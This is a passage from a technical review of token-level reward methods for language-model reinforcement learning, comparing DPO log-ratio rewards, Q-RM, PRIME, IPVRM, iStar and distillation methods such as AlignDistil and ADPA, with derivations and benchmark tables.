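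Chen and colleagues argue that, at the optimum, a token's $Z$ differs from the average $Z$ over possible tokens by exactly as much as its Q-value differs from the average Q-value. A token's Q-value is the total future reward expected after choosing it, if the optimal policy generates the rest. Since $Z$ is supposed to include future reward already, they don't use GAE. With PPO, a token's advantage is its standardized score minus the KL penalty and the critic's prediction. With REINFORCE, they multiply each token's update by its standardized score.

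The Q-RM loss, like the DPO loss, constrains only whole responses. Q-RM is arguably even less constrained, because Chen and colleagues drop the normalization that helps determine DPO's token values. They drop it to make training practical, arguing that an optimal policy is almost deterministic. Any advantage Q-RM has must therefore come from how the network generalizes.

For the main experiments, they built every reward model from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and trained policies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The preference pairs consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K and 95,000 for MATH, a set of competition problems. The DPO log ratio was the only source of preference information in its runs, as in RTO's summarization variant. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt:

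| Training method | Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | none | 63.08 | 27.57 |
| DPO on the policy itself | none | 68.16 | 29.80 |
| PPO | Sequence-level reward model | 66.26 | 27.22 |
| PPO | DPO log ratio | 68.67 | 27.39 |
| PPO | Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 |
| REINFORCE | Sequence-level reward model | 67.55 | 29.60 |
| REINFORCE | DPO log ratio | 68.54 | 26.55 |
| REINFORCE | Q-RM | 72.10 | 34.45 |

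Q-RM beats the log ratio by about 3.6 points on GSM8K, which is about two standard errors of the difference. On MATH, it leads by 5.6 to 7.9 points. This lead is clear because MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error of the difference is only about 0.9 points.

On MATH, both policies trained with the log ratio as the reward scored slightly below the SFT model. Applying DPO directly to the three-billion-parameter policy gave a better average over the two tests than PPO with rewards from a 70-billion-parameter DPO model.

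### An unfavorable setting for the final score

Under PPO, the log ratio did slightly better than the sequence-level reward model, but this is weak evidence for token rewards because heavy discounting put the sequence-level model at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per token, so a final score of 1 adds only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, to the return of a token 100 places earlier. Even a perfect critic's value estimates would barely change after an early mistake. Their GAE setting of $\lambda = 0.8$ further reduces the final score's direct effect on early tokens. Discounting affects the token rewards less because they arrive immediately, and Q-RM avoids the problem because its advantages leave out later rewards.

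The order mostly reverses in the REINFORCE runs, which don't use GAE. The sequence-level reward model beats the log ratio by 3 points on MATH and trails by only 1 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on AlpacaEval 2, where the log ratio's length-controlled score was higher than the reward model's under PPO (25.8 to 24.3) but lower under REINFORCE (24.5 to 26.5). On QA-Feedback, a reading comprehension task, the log ratio was barely ahead under PPO and clearly behind under REINFORCE. One would expect this pattern if discounting had weakened the reward model's PPO runs, so those runs are weak evidence that the log ratio is the better reward.

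Discounting also affects one of the paper's two claims about speed. On GSM8K, Q-RM reached comparable accuracy with about one-twelfth as many training samples as PPO with the sequence-level reward model, the baseline that the discount factor hurts most. On MATH, the paper claims an elevenfold speedup over a step-level reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Chen and colleagues trained that model on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual steps. Q-RM reached 31.6% on MATH, and the step-level model peaked at 28.2%. Neither claim compares Q-RM's speed with that of the DPO log ratio.

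### Large rewards for line breaks

Chen and colleagues also show which tokens get the largest rewards in sample solutions. In one GSM8K problem, the DPO log ratio is high at line breaks in both the correct and incorrect solutions, while numbers that decide the answer, such as "\$7" and "\$133", get little reward or penalty. Q-RM gives a correct "0.05" a high score and an incorrect "\$135" a low one.

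DPO training does little to prevent this. If both solutions in a pair have the same number of line breaks, the rewards for those breaks cancel in the loss, whatever their size. During PPO they no longer cancel, because the policy can write more line breaks. With RTO's chat weight of 0.05, 20 extra breaks with a log ratio of +1 each would add as much reward as a one-point increase in the final score.

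These examples were selected, as was the altered Reddit summary in which the log ratio did identify the wrong words. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests the log ratio more systematically on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in step-by-step solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the DPO log ratio got an average F1 score of 27.8 out of 100.

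They then kept a log ratio of two language models as the basis of the reward but trained it to predict, at every point in a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. The score rose to 39.1. In policy training with GRPO, the new reward also raised average accuracy on reasoning problems from 14.0% to 16.3%. The log-ratio form therefore seems less of a problem than training that constrains only whole responses. Gao and colleagues also argue that the reward model needs frequent updates because the policy drifts. RTO doesn't make these updates, since its DPO model is frozen.

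### Accuracy and policy quality

Chen and colleagues found that PPO with Q-RM rewards produced the best math policies, but Q-RM was the least accurate at choosing between complete responses, both on GSM8K pairs and on RewardBench. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the sequence-level reward model chose correctly 87.2% of the time, the DPO log ratio 84.7% and Q-RM 82.2%. The PPO policies trained on these rewards ranked in the opposite order on the math tests.

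Accuracy on pairs of responses can't measure the timing of rewards. If one reward gives its whole total at the last token and another divides the same total among all the tokens, they rank every pair identically. Delaying the DPO rewards could therefore hurt RTO's chat policy without changing the rewards' accuracy. For the same reason, the accuracy gaps that Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues measured are evidence about the objective PPO would have with a log ratio as its reward, but little evidence about how well the log ratio assigns credit to individual tokens.

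### Lower demands on a shaping signal

RTO's defenders can reply that its token rewards can shape learning without setting the goal, as they do in RS-PPO, which did as well as RTO on chat. In the line-break example, RS-PPO would wait until the last token and then subtract the full point given for the 20 extra breaks. Whether the breaks counted as an improvement would then depend on the final score.

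*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the DPO reward is determined only up to potential shaping, so its token values aren't uniquely correct. They can still be useful as a shaping signal if they point PPO toward better tokens more often than not.

This reply doesn't apply to every version of RTO, because the summarization variant has no separate final score and the published chat recipe keeps the DPO total in the reward. Even RS-PPO rewards an unnecessary line break almost as much as RTO does until its critic learns to predict the subtraction.

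A shaping signal that does no lasting harm may still help little. Gao and colleagues tried a method that keeps a verifier's judgment of the final answer and adds log-ratio rewards for the tokens the policy wrote and for likely alternatives. The gains were limited when the log ratios were unreliable, and more consistent when the log ratios had been trained at every point in the solution. So token rewards can be less accurate when there is a separate final score, but their quality still affects how much they help.

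One could test whether RTO's gain comes from the DPO model's scores for individual tokens by shuffling those rewards among the tokens of each response. The total would stay the same and some reward would still arrive early, but a token's reward would no longer depend on how good that token was. If shuffled rewards worked as well as the originals, the gain would not come from the token-level scores.

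## Rewards trained on outcomes and updated during training

RTO's DPO model learns from pairs of responses and then stays frozen. In math and coding, a program can check each finished answer and give it an outcome label, right or wrong. Researchers have used these labels to train log-ratio rewards without pairs, and to keep updating those rewards on the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. Their results help show which weaknesses come from the log ratio itself and which come from DPO training or from freezing the reward.

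### Token scores from any outcome loss

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that token scores don't depend on the DPO loss. Take any whole-response reward of the form $r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and add up its token terms only as far as token $t$. The partial sum satisfies

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\Big].$$

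The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The reward for a token or a reasoning step is the change in $q$ over that token or step.

This average gives more weight to continuations with higher rewards. Suppose the reference model would finish a partial solution in one of two equally likely ways, with rewards of 1 and −1. The ordinary average is 0, but at $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the paper's experiments, $q_t$ is 0.97. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks.

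The identity holds for the learned reward even if that reward is wrong. Since the average covers every possible continuation, $q_t$ can be wrong if $r_\theta$ is wrong on responses unlike those in training.

With outcome labels, the reward model can learn from one response at a time. Let $l$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,l \log \sigma(r_\theta(y)) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)\big].$$

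Yuan and colleagues compared it with the DPO loss by training reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems. They then used each reward model to select from 4, 16 or 64 solutions to new problems, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Three language models generated the solutions, and a single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average.

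| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log ratio, DPO loss | 50.4 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy, equal numbers of right and wrong solutions per problem | 49.0 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8 |
| Log probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8 |

The DPO loss works slightly better when there are eight solutions per problem. With only two, many problems don't have both a right and a wrong solution, so DPO has too little data. Cross-entropy still produced a useful reward model from one solution per problem. Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations from it, needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

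The last row shows that reward training accounts for only part of the gain, since choosing by the starting model's own probabilities gives 6.7 of the 11.3 points by which the DPO version improves on a single solution.

The same models became worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before this training, 25.8% after DPO training and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. A log-ratio model can therefore score responses well even if it is a poor policy, which is one reason to train a separate policy on its rewards, as RTO does.

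### How PRIME works

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built this kind of reward into a reinforcement learning method, PRIME. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model. Every token reward is therefore zero at first, and there is no separate stage of reward training. Each round of PRIME has six steps:

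1. The policy writes several responses, normally four, to each prompt in a batch.
2. A verifier marks each response as right or wrong, and a filter removes some prompts according to the share of correct responses.
3. The reward model and the reference model compute the log ratio of every token.
4. Cross-entropy training on the new outcome labels updates the reward model.
5. PRIME combines the outcome and token rewards into an advantage for each token.
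6. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy.

In this default version, the token rewards come from the reward model as it was before the update. Recomputing them after the update made the reward model more accurate but hardly changed how well the policy learned.

In step 5, PRIME compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt, so it needs no critic. This method is called leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO). If one of four responses is correct, the outcome part of the advantage is $1 - 0 = 1$ for the correct response and $0 - 1/3 \approx -0.33$ for each incorrect one. To get the full advantage at a token, PRIME subtracts the average token reward in the other responses from each token reward, sums the results from that token to the end of the response, and adds the sum to the outcome part.

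### Gains and costs

Cui and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms, each with and without PRIME's token rewards. After 240 steps, the average scores on seven math and programming benchmarks were:

| Algorithm | Verifier only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

PRIME improves all four averages by 1.7 to 4.1 points. A longer run beat the starting model by 16.7 points on five math benchmarks, but that includes any gain that training with the verifier alone would have produced.

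PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps, which the paper reports as 2.5 times the sample efficiency. The training reward is the verifier's judgment, so PRIME can't raise it just by increasing the log ratios. But like RTO's one-eighth figure, the 2.5 figure depends on how early the baseline stopped improving.

A PRIME step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds for an RLOO step, although the paper's text gives 24%. Almost all of the extra time went into training the reward model. PRIME still reached the same training reward as RLOO in about half the time.

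### Whole-response scores or token-level credit

Cui and colleagues describe their token rewards as potential shaping but, as in RTO, each response's total reward still includes its total log ratio.

One of their experiments suggests that this total is important. They tried two ways of using the reward model with REINFORCE, without discounting. Let $r_o(y)$ be the verifier's reward, $r_\phi(y)$ the total scaled log ratio of the response, and $v_t$ the part of that total that comes from tokens before $t$. If the reward model serves as a critic, the advantage is

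$$A_t = r_o(y) - v_t.$$

If it supplies token rewards, as in PRIME, the rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $r_\phi(y) - v_t$, so the advantage is

$$A_t = r_o(y) - v_t + r_\phi(y).$$

The only difference between the formulas is that PRIME adds the total log ratio at every token. PRIME's version did much better than both the critic version and plain REINFORCE.

As in RTO with $\lambda = 1$, subtracting $v_t$ doesn't change the average update. Apart from effects on variance and clipping, PRIME's token rewards therefore work like a second score for the whole response. That score might help by distinguishing between responses that get the same verifier score, such as a nearly correct solution and a completely wrong one.

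In the RTO chat results, by contrast, subtracting the total log ratio in RS-PPO did not hurt performance, while delaying the token rewards removed most of the gain. At RTO's $\lambda$ of 0.95, the timing of rewards can affect the average update in a way that it can't in this version of PRIME. PRIME's gains are therefore weak evidence that log ratios assign credit to the right tokens.

Adding up token rewards also adds up their errors. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that when a method sums step rewards, a policy can exploit steps whose rewards are mistakenly high. An alternative called PURE assigns the lowest reward in the solution to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps.

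### Frozen and updated reward models

To test the effect of updates, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models before starting reinforcement learning. They froze the reward model in one run and updated it on the policy's responses in another. During both runs, they measured how often the reward model ranked a correct response above an incorrect one.

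The frozen model started out accurate but gradually got worse as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate, and its policy performed better. The paper shows these results as curves from individual runs, so we don't know how much they would vary between repeated runs.

This experiment tracks accuracy through a training run, which the tests of DPO log ratios on unfamiliar text did not do. RTO's DPO model also learned from other models' responses, so it may lose accuracy in the same way. The drop might be smaller in RTO's chat runs, which make only one pass through the prompts and penalize drift from the reference model.

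A reward model with no advance training greatly outperformed the one trained on 500,000 responses. It started as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model and learned only from the policy's responses. Cui and colleagues suggest that this avoids most of the mismatch between the text a reward model is trained on and the text it scores.

The choice of loss seems to matter less than updating the reward model. In a 96-step trial, updating it with the DPO loss gave an average score of 32.4, compared with 32.3 for cross-entropy. The size of the reward model also made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

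Updating a reward model during training can also make it worse. Gao and colleagues found that simple updates on Llama-3.2-1B soon reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance, and that the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. They attribute the collapse to unbalanced labels, since the policy gets nearly all easy problems right and nearly all hard ones wrong.

Their remedy weights each correct response by $1-\mu$ and each incorrect one by $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of responses to the prompt that are correct. With ten responses and $\mu = 0.9$, the nine correct ones have a combined weight of 0.9, equal to that of the single incorrect one. The remedy also shifts the loss according to the prompt's difficulty, so that the reward model doesn't get credit for predicting success on an easy problem. With both changes, the updated model beat the frozen one. PRIME's filter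 may have prevented a similar collapse by removing the most unbalanced prompts.

RTO can't use this procedure directly, because no program can check whether a chat answer is good. Developers could collect new human preferences during training, but this would be slow. They could also use RTO's sequence-level reward model to rank the new responses, but the DPO model would then learn the reward model's mistakes.

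### Training on every prefix

A reward model that is updated during training can still give poor token scores, because cross-entropy training, like DPO, constrains only the total score for a finished response. Gao and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and use, since reinforcement learning uses scores for parts of a response.

Their improved log-ratio reward, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), trains the partial sums directly. It divides the sum by its length, so that longer prefixes don't automatically get larger values:

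$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Every prefix then receives the label of the finished response, and training minimizes the average over $t$ of

$$-\big[\,l \log \sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\big].$$

The margin $m$ pushes the values of prefixes from correct and incorrect solutions further apart.

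A sound first step is labeled a failure if a later mistake makes the solution wrong, but the same opening can also occur in correct solutions, where it is labeled a success. If six of ten solutions with that opening are correct and the margin is zero, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\bar v_t) = 0.6$, the observed success rate. Long prefixes almost never recur, so the network has to generalize from similar ones.

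This chance of success assumes that the current policy writes the rest of the solution, whereas the $V^*$ in RTO's derivation assumes an optimal policy. IPVRM's target is therefore closer to what a critic should predict, and it changes as the policy improves.

The improvement on ProcessBench that Gao and colleagues found with Qwen3-0.6B also appeared with three other base models. The F1 scores were:

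| Base model | DPO | Cross-entropy | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

Replacing pairs with outcome labels doesn't help here. Training on every prefix helps all four base models, although the gain is small for the largest.

They also trained policies, all with a verifier's judgment of the final answer. The average accuracies on five math benchmarks were:

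| Base model | GRPO, verifier only | PRIME | GRPO with DPO log ratios | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

Adding DPO log ratios to the verifier's reward helps with two base models and hurts with the other two. IPVRM helps with all four, but by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B. In these runs by other researchers, PRIME beats GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and does worse than GRPO on the Llama models. The PRIME paper reports larger and more consistent gains.

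Even IPVRM's scores provide little information about individual tokens. Gao and colleagues cut off solutions at random points, added each of the five most likely next tokens in turn, and let the policy finish all 2,500 resulting prefixes. The value of a prefix predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance), but the change in value at the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The test is noisy because each prefix had one continuation and a single token rarely decides the result. Still, Gao and colleagues conclude that the token reward is useful as a local signal, not as an estimate of eventual success.

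### Rewards for agents

An agent alternates between writing text and receiving information from outside, such as a web page or another speaker's reply. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, a log-ratio method for agents. Like PRIME, iStar updates its reward model during training, but it uses the DPO loss on pairs of trajectories, one more successful than the other. The reference model is a recent copy of the policy.

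iStar gives one reward to each complete action, including the reasoning that precedes it. It standardizes these step rewards and the outcome rewards separately, then adds the resulting advantages. The researchers tested these choices in WebShop, a simulated online store, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table gives success rates from one run each:

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
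|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards added to the outcome reward before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Token rewards instead of step rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

iStar succeeded in 86.5% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three runs, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for RLOO. RTO rewards individual tokens and adds those rewards to the final score before computing advantages, and iStar did better when it did neither. This may not apply to chat, because an agent's trajectory contains many actions, while a chat response is only one.

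Liu and colleagues also trained agents for SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations without a right answer. A judge's goal-completion score from 0 to 10 replaced the verifier. Compared with GRPO, iStar raised the score in hard situations from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The results still show that developers can keep a log-ratio reward up to date without a verifier if they rely on a judge's scores.

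### When the environment is unpredictable

Liu and colleagues base their theory on the RTO proof, in which the value terms cancel along a response only if transitions are deterministic. Another speaker's reply is hard to predict, so for agents they no longer cancel. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, worked out which parts of the theory still hold. For the optimal policy,

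$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The right-hand side is exactly the optimal advantage of action $a$, even in an unpredictable environment. Oh and colleagues call it the progress advantage.

In the earlier example, a search query leads on average to a state worth 0.6. The results might be good half the time, for a value of 1.0, and poor half the time, for a value of 0.2. The log ratio gives the query the same credit in both cases, which is fair because the agent doesn't control the results.

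Unpredictability causes more trouble for RTO's derivation in the DPO stage than in the PPO stage. If PPO used the log ratios of $\pi^*$ as rewards, their sum would be 0.4 too high after poor results and 0.4 too low after good ones. These errors average out for any policy, so PPO would still optimize the right objective.

DPO, however, must learn the log ratios from comparisons of complete trajectories. Its loss attributes the whole difference in score to the agent's tokens, even if one trajectory won because of lucky search results. More data reduces the noise, but even with unlimited data the DPO model could differ from $\pi^*$, because the Bradley-Terry curve is nonlinear and the effects of good and bad luck don't simply cancel. The existing RTO experiments avoid this problem because the policy writes all the text after the prompt.

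Oh and colleagues tested the progress advantage in two simple games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO, then used the log ratio of the trained model to the starting model to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 game setups. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, the chosen attempt always succeeded. In FrozenLake, a move works as intended only 80% of the time. The choices there were better than random but often failed, as one would expect from a score that measures the quality of decisions but not luck.

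The choice of reference model also mattered. In Sokoban, using the related base model as the reference instead of the true starting model left only a 4.1-point advantage over random choice. RTO avoids this error because its reference is the model that DPO training started from.

Using progress advantage to choose among eight attempts raised the average success rate on four larger agent benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, although a single fixed method also beat the alternatives. They used the scores only to judge finished attempts, not to train a new policy.

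## Distilling the log ratio without a standard PPO run

PPO learns only from the tokens the policy samples, but the DPO model and the reference model give a log ratio for every token in the vocabulary. Once developers choose a KL weight, these log ratios define a target distribution for the next token, and the policy can be trained to match it directly. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities at every token. AlignDistil and ADPA use DPO log ratios in this way, while Extreme Region Policy Distillation (ERPD) uses log ratios from a model trained on outcome labels.

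### From a reward to a target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, start from the same objective as RTO's summarization variant, with the DPO log ratio as the reward and a KL penalty. Let $k$ be the weight of the log ratio divided by the weight of the penalty, the same ratio that determines the optimal policy under RTO's reward. The teacher's probability for a token $v$ after the prefix $s$ is

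$$\pi_T(v \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)}\right)^{k}.$$

This teacher is easy to compute because its logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) are $k$ times the DPO model's logits plus $(1-k)$ times the reference model's.

Their theorem states that maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to this teacher, summed over the tokens of the policy's own responses. But the proof drops $Z(s)$ as a constant. It is the same for every possible next token after a given prefix, but it differs between prefixes, and the policy affects which prefixes it reaches. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps this term in the corresponding identity for a single prefix. Adding that identity up over a response gives

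$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[k \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big(\log Z(s_h) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big)\right].$$

If $k=1$, then $Z(s)=1$ after every prefix and the theorem is exact for whole responses. For other values of $k$, the equivalence holds only for the choice of the next token after a fixed prefix. When $k$ is above 1, $\log Z(s)$ is zero where the two models assign the same next-token probabilities and positive where they differ. The full objective therefore includes a bonus for reaching prefixes where these probabilities differ strongly, which AlignDistil's objective omits.

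This makes a large difference in the earlier example with two-token responses. After token a, both models give c and d equal probability, so $Z=1$. After token b, the DPO model gives c a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 50%, so $Z$ is about 9.4 at $k=5$. The token-by-token teacher does not account for this difference in $Z$ and chooses token a first 88% of the time. Multiplying the odds of b by 9.4 lowers that to 45%, which matches the whole-response optimum.

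### How AlignDistil builds its teacher

To make up for the weaker generalization that Lin and colleagues found in DPO log ratios, Zhang and colleagues train a second, reverse DPO model on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The reward becomes the log ratio of the ordinary DPO model to the reverse one, and the ordinary DPO model replaces the original reference model in the KL penalty. The teacher's logits are then

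$$z_T = z_{\text{dpo}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{dpo}} - z_{\text{rev}}),$$

so the teacher goes beyond the DPO model, in the direction away from the reverse model.

On 1,000 UltraFeedback test pairs, the ordinary log ratio was 69.5% accurate, the contrastive log ratio 71.3% and a sequence-level reward model 71.2%. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance. The policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 16.5 to 19.5 with the contrastive reward, an increase of about 1.5 standard errors.

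The strength $\alpha$ varies by token. It equals 0.001 plus a constant $r$ times the total variation distance between the two DPO models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reverse model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance is 0.1, so with $r=15$, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the teacher's probabilities are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. Where the two models agree, the teacher is the DPO model.

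A constant $\alpha$ gave a less favorable balance between score and length than an adaptive one. At $\alpha=1.8$, the policy scored 21.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with an average response length of 3,644, compared with 21.2 and 2,424 for the adaptive version. Raising the constant to 2.0 gave the highest score, 25.2, but increased the average length to 4,434.

### AlignDistil against PPO and RTO

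Zhang and colleagues trained two small chat models on UltraFeedback and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The off-policy version of AlignDistil distills on the preferred responses in the dataset, so it generates no text during training. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and style-controlled Arena-Hard scores:

| Method | Qwen2-1.5B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2-1.5B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-1.5B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Arena-Hard |
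|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 6.4 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 10.7 | 6.8 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.9 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| RTO, early version | 8.9 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| AlignDistil, off-policy | 11.8 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| AlignDistil, on-policy | 12.9 | 6.7 | 19.5 | 23.0 |

AlignDistil beats RTO in every column, but the comparison uses the early form of RTO, which has no sequence-level score. Zhang and colleagues found that this form tended to produce very long responses, so they set its KL weight to 0.05 to stabilize it. The published recipe might have done better.

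AlignDistil's lead over RTO may come from the reverse DPO model in its contrastive log ratio rather than from replacing PPO. With the ordinary log ratio, on-policy AlignDistil scored 16.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same as RTO, so distillation matched PPO without needing a critic. DPO with a smaller $\beta$ came close to AlignDistil on both benchmarks with Qwen2-1.5B, but trailed it by at least five points with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

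These runs are another outside test of RTO against PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, RTO leads by 4.1 points with Qwen2-1.5B, about three standard errors, and trails by 1.5 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, less than one standard error. In a separate experiment on Reddit summarization, RTO won 90.8% of 1,000 comparisons with the SFT model, while PPO won 87.7% and the two versions of AlignDistil won about 92.5%. PPO clearly worked in this experiment, unlike in the summarization runs of Zhong and colleagues, and RTO's advantage over it was much smaller than in those runs.

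AlignDistil also raised its training reward more than twice as fast as REINFORCE did with the same contrastive per-token rewards. Rewarding only the complete response was slowest. Zhang and colleagues attribute AlignDistil's speed to using the whole vocabulary at each position instead of one sampled token. But their REINFORCE baseline also adds up all later rewards, which makes its updates noisier, and it has no critic to reduce that noise, so the experiment doesn't show that AlignDistil learns twice as fast as PPO.

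### A large teacher for a small student

Advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA) uses the log ratios of a large model to train a smaller one. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, first train a large model with DPO and keep its pre-DPO version as the reference. The student writes one response to each prompt, and the two large models compute log ratios after every prefix of that response. The student then minimizes

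$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_h) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(v \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_h)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response from the dataset. The second term favors tokens that became more probable during the teacher's DPO training. Used alone, it would lead the student to put all its probability on the token with the highest log ratio, so the supervised loss is needed to counter it. In a test with one student model, quality fell when $\gamma$ exceeded 3.

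ADPA+ first trains the student to imitate the DPO teacher on both preferred and rejected responses, then applies ADPA. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, after training on a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs:

| Student | Teacher | Student before | DPO on student | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | Mistral-7B | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
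| LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
| Danube2-1.8B | Mistral-7B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

ADPA+ closed more of the gap between student and teacher when the student was larger: 7% for the 500-million-parameter student, 25% and 33% for the next two, and 59% for the largest. The teachers also differed, so student size may not be the only cause. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge preferred ADPA to DPO in 65% of comparisons for the smallest student and 71% for the largest.

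When Gao and colleagues removed the reference model and trained students toward the DPO teacher's probabilities alone, the 500-million-parameter student won only 31.6% of comparisons with standard ADPA, and the 7-billion-parameter student won 46.2%. A small student probably can't copy everything a large teacher does, and the log ratio isolates what preference training changed.

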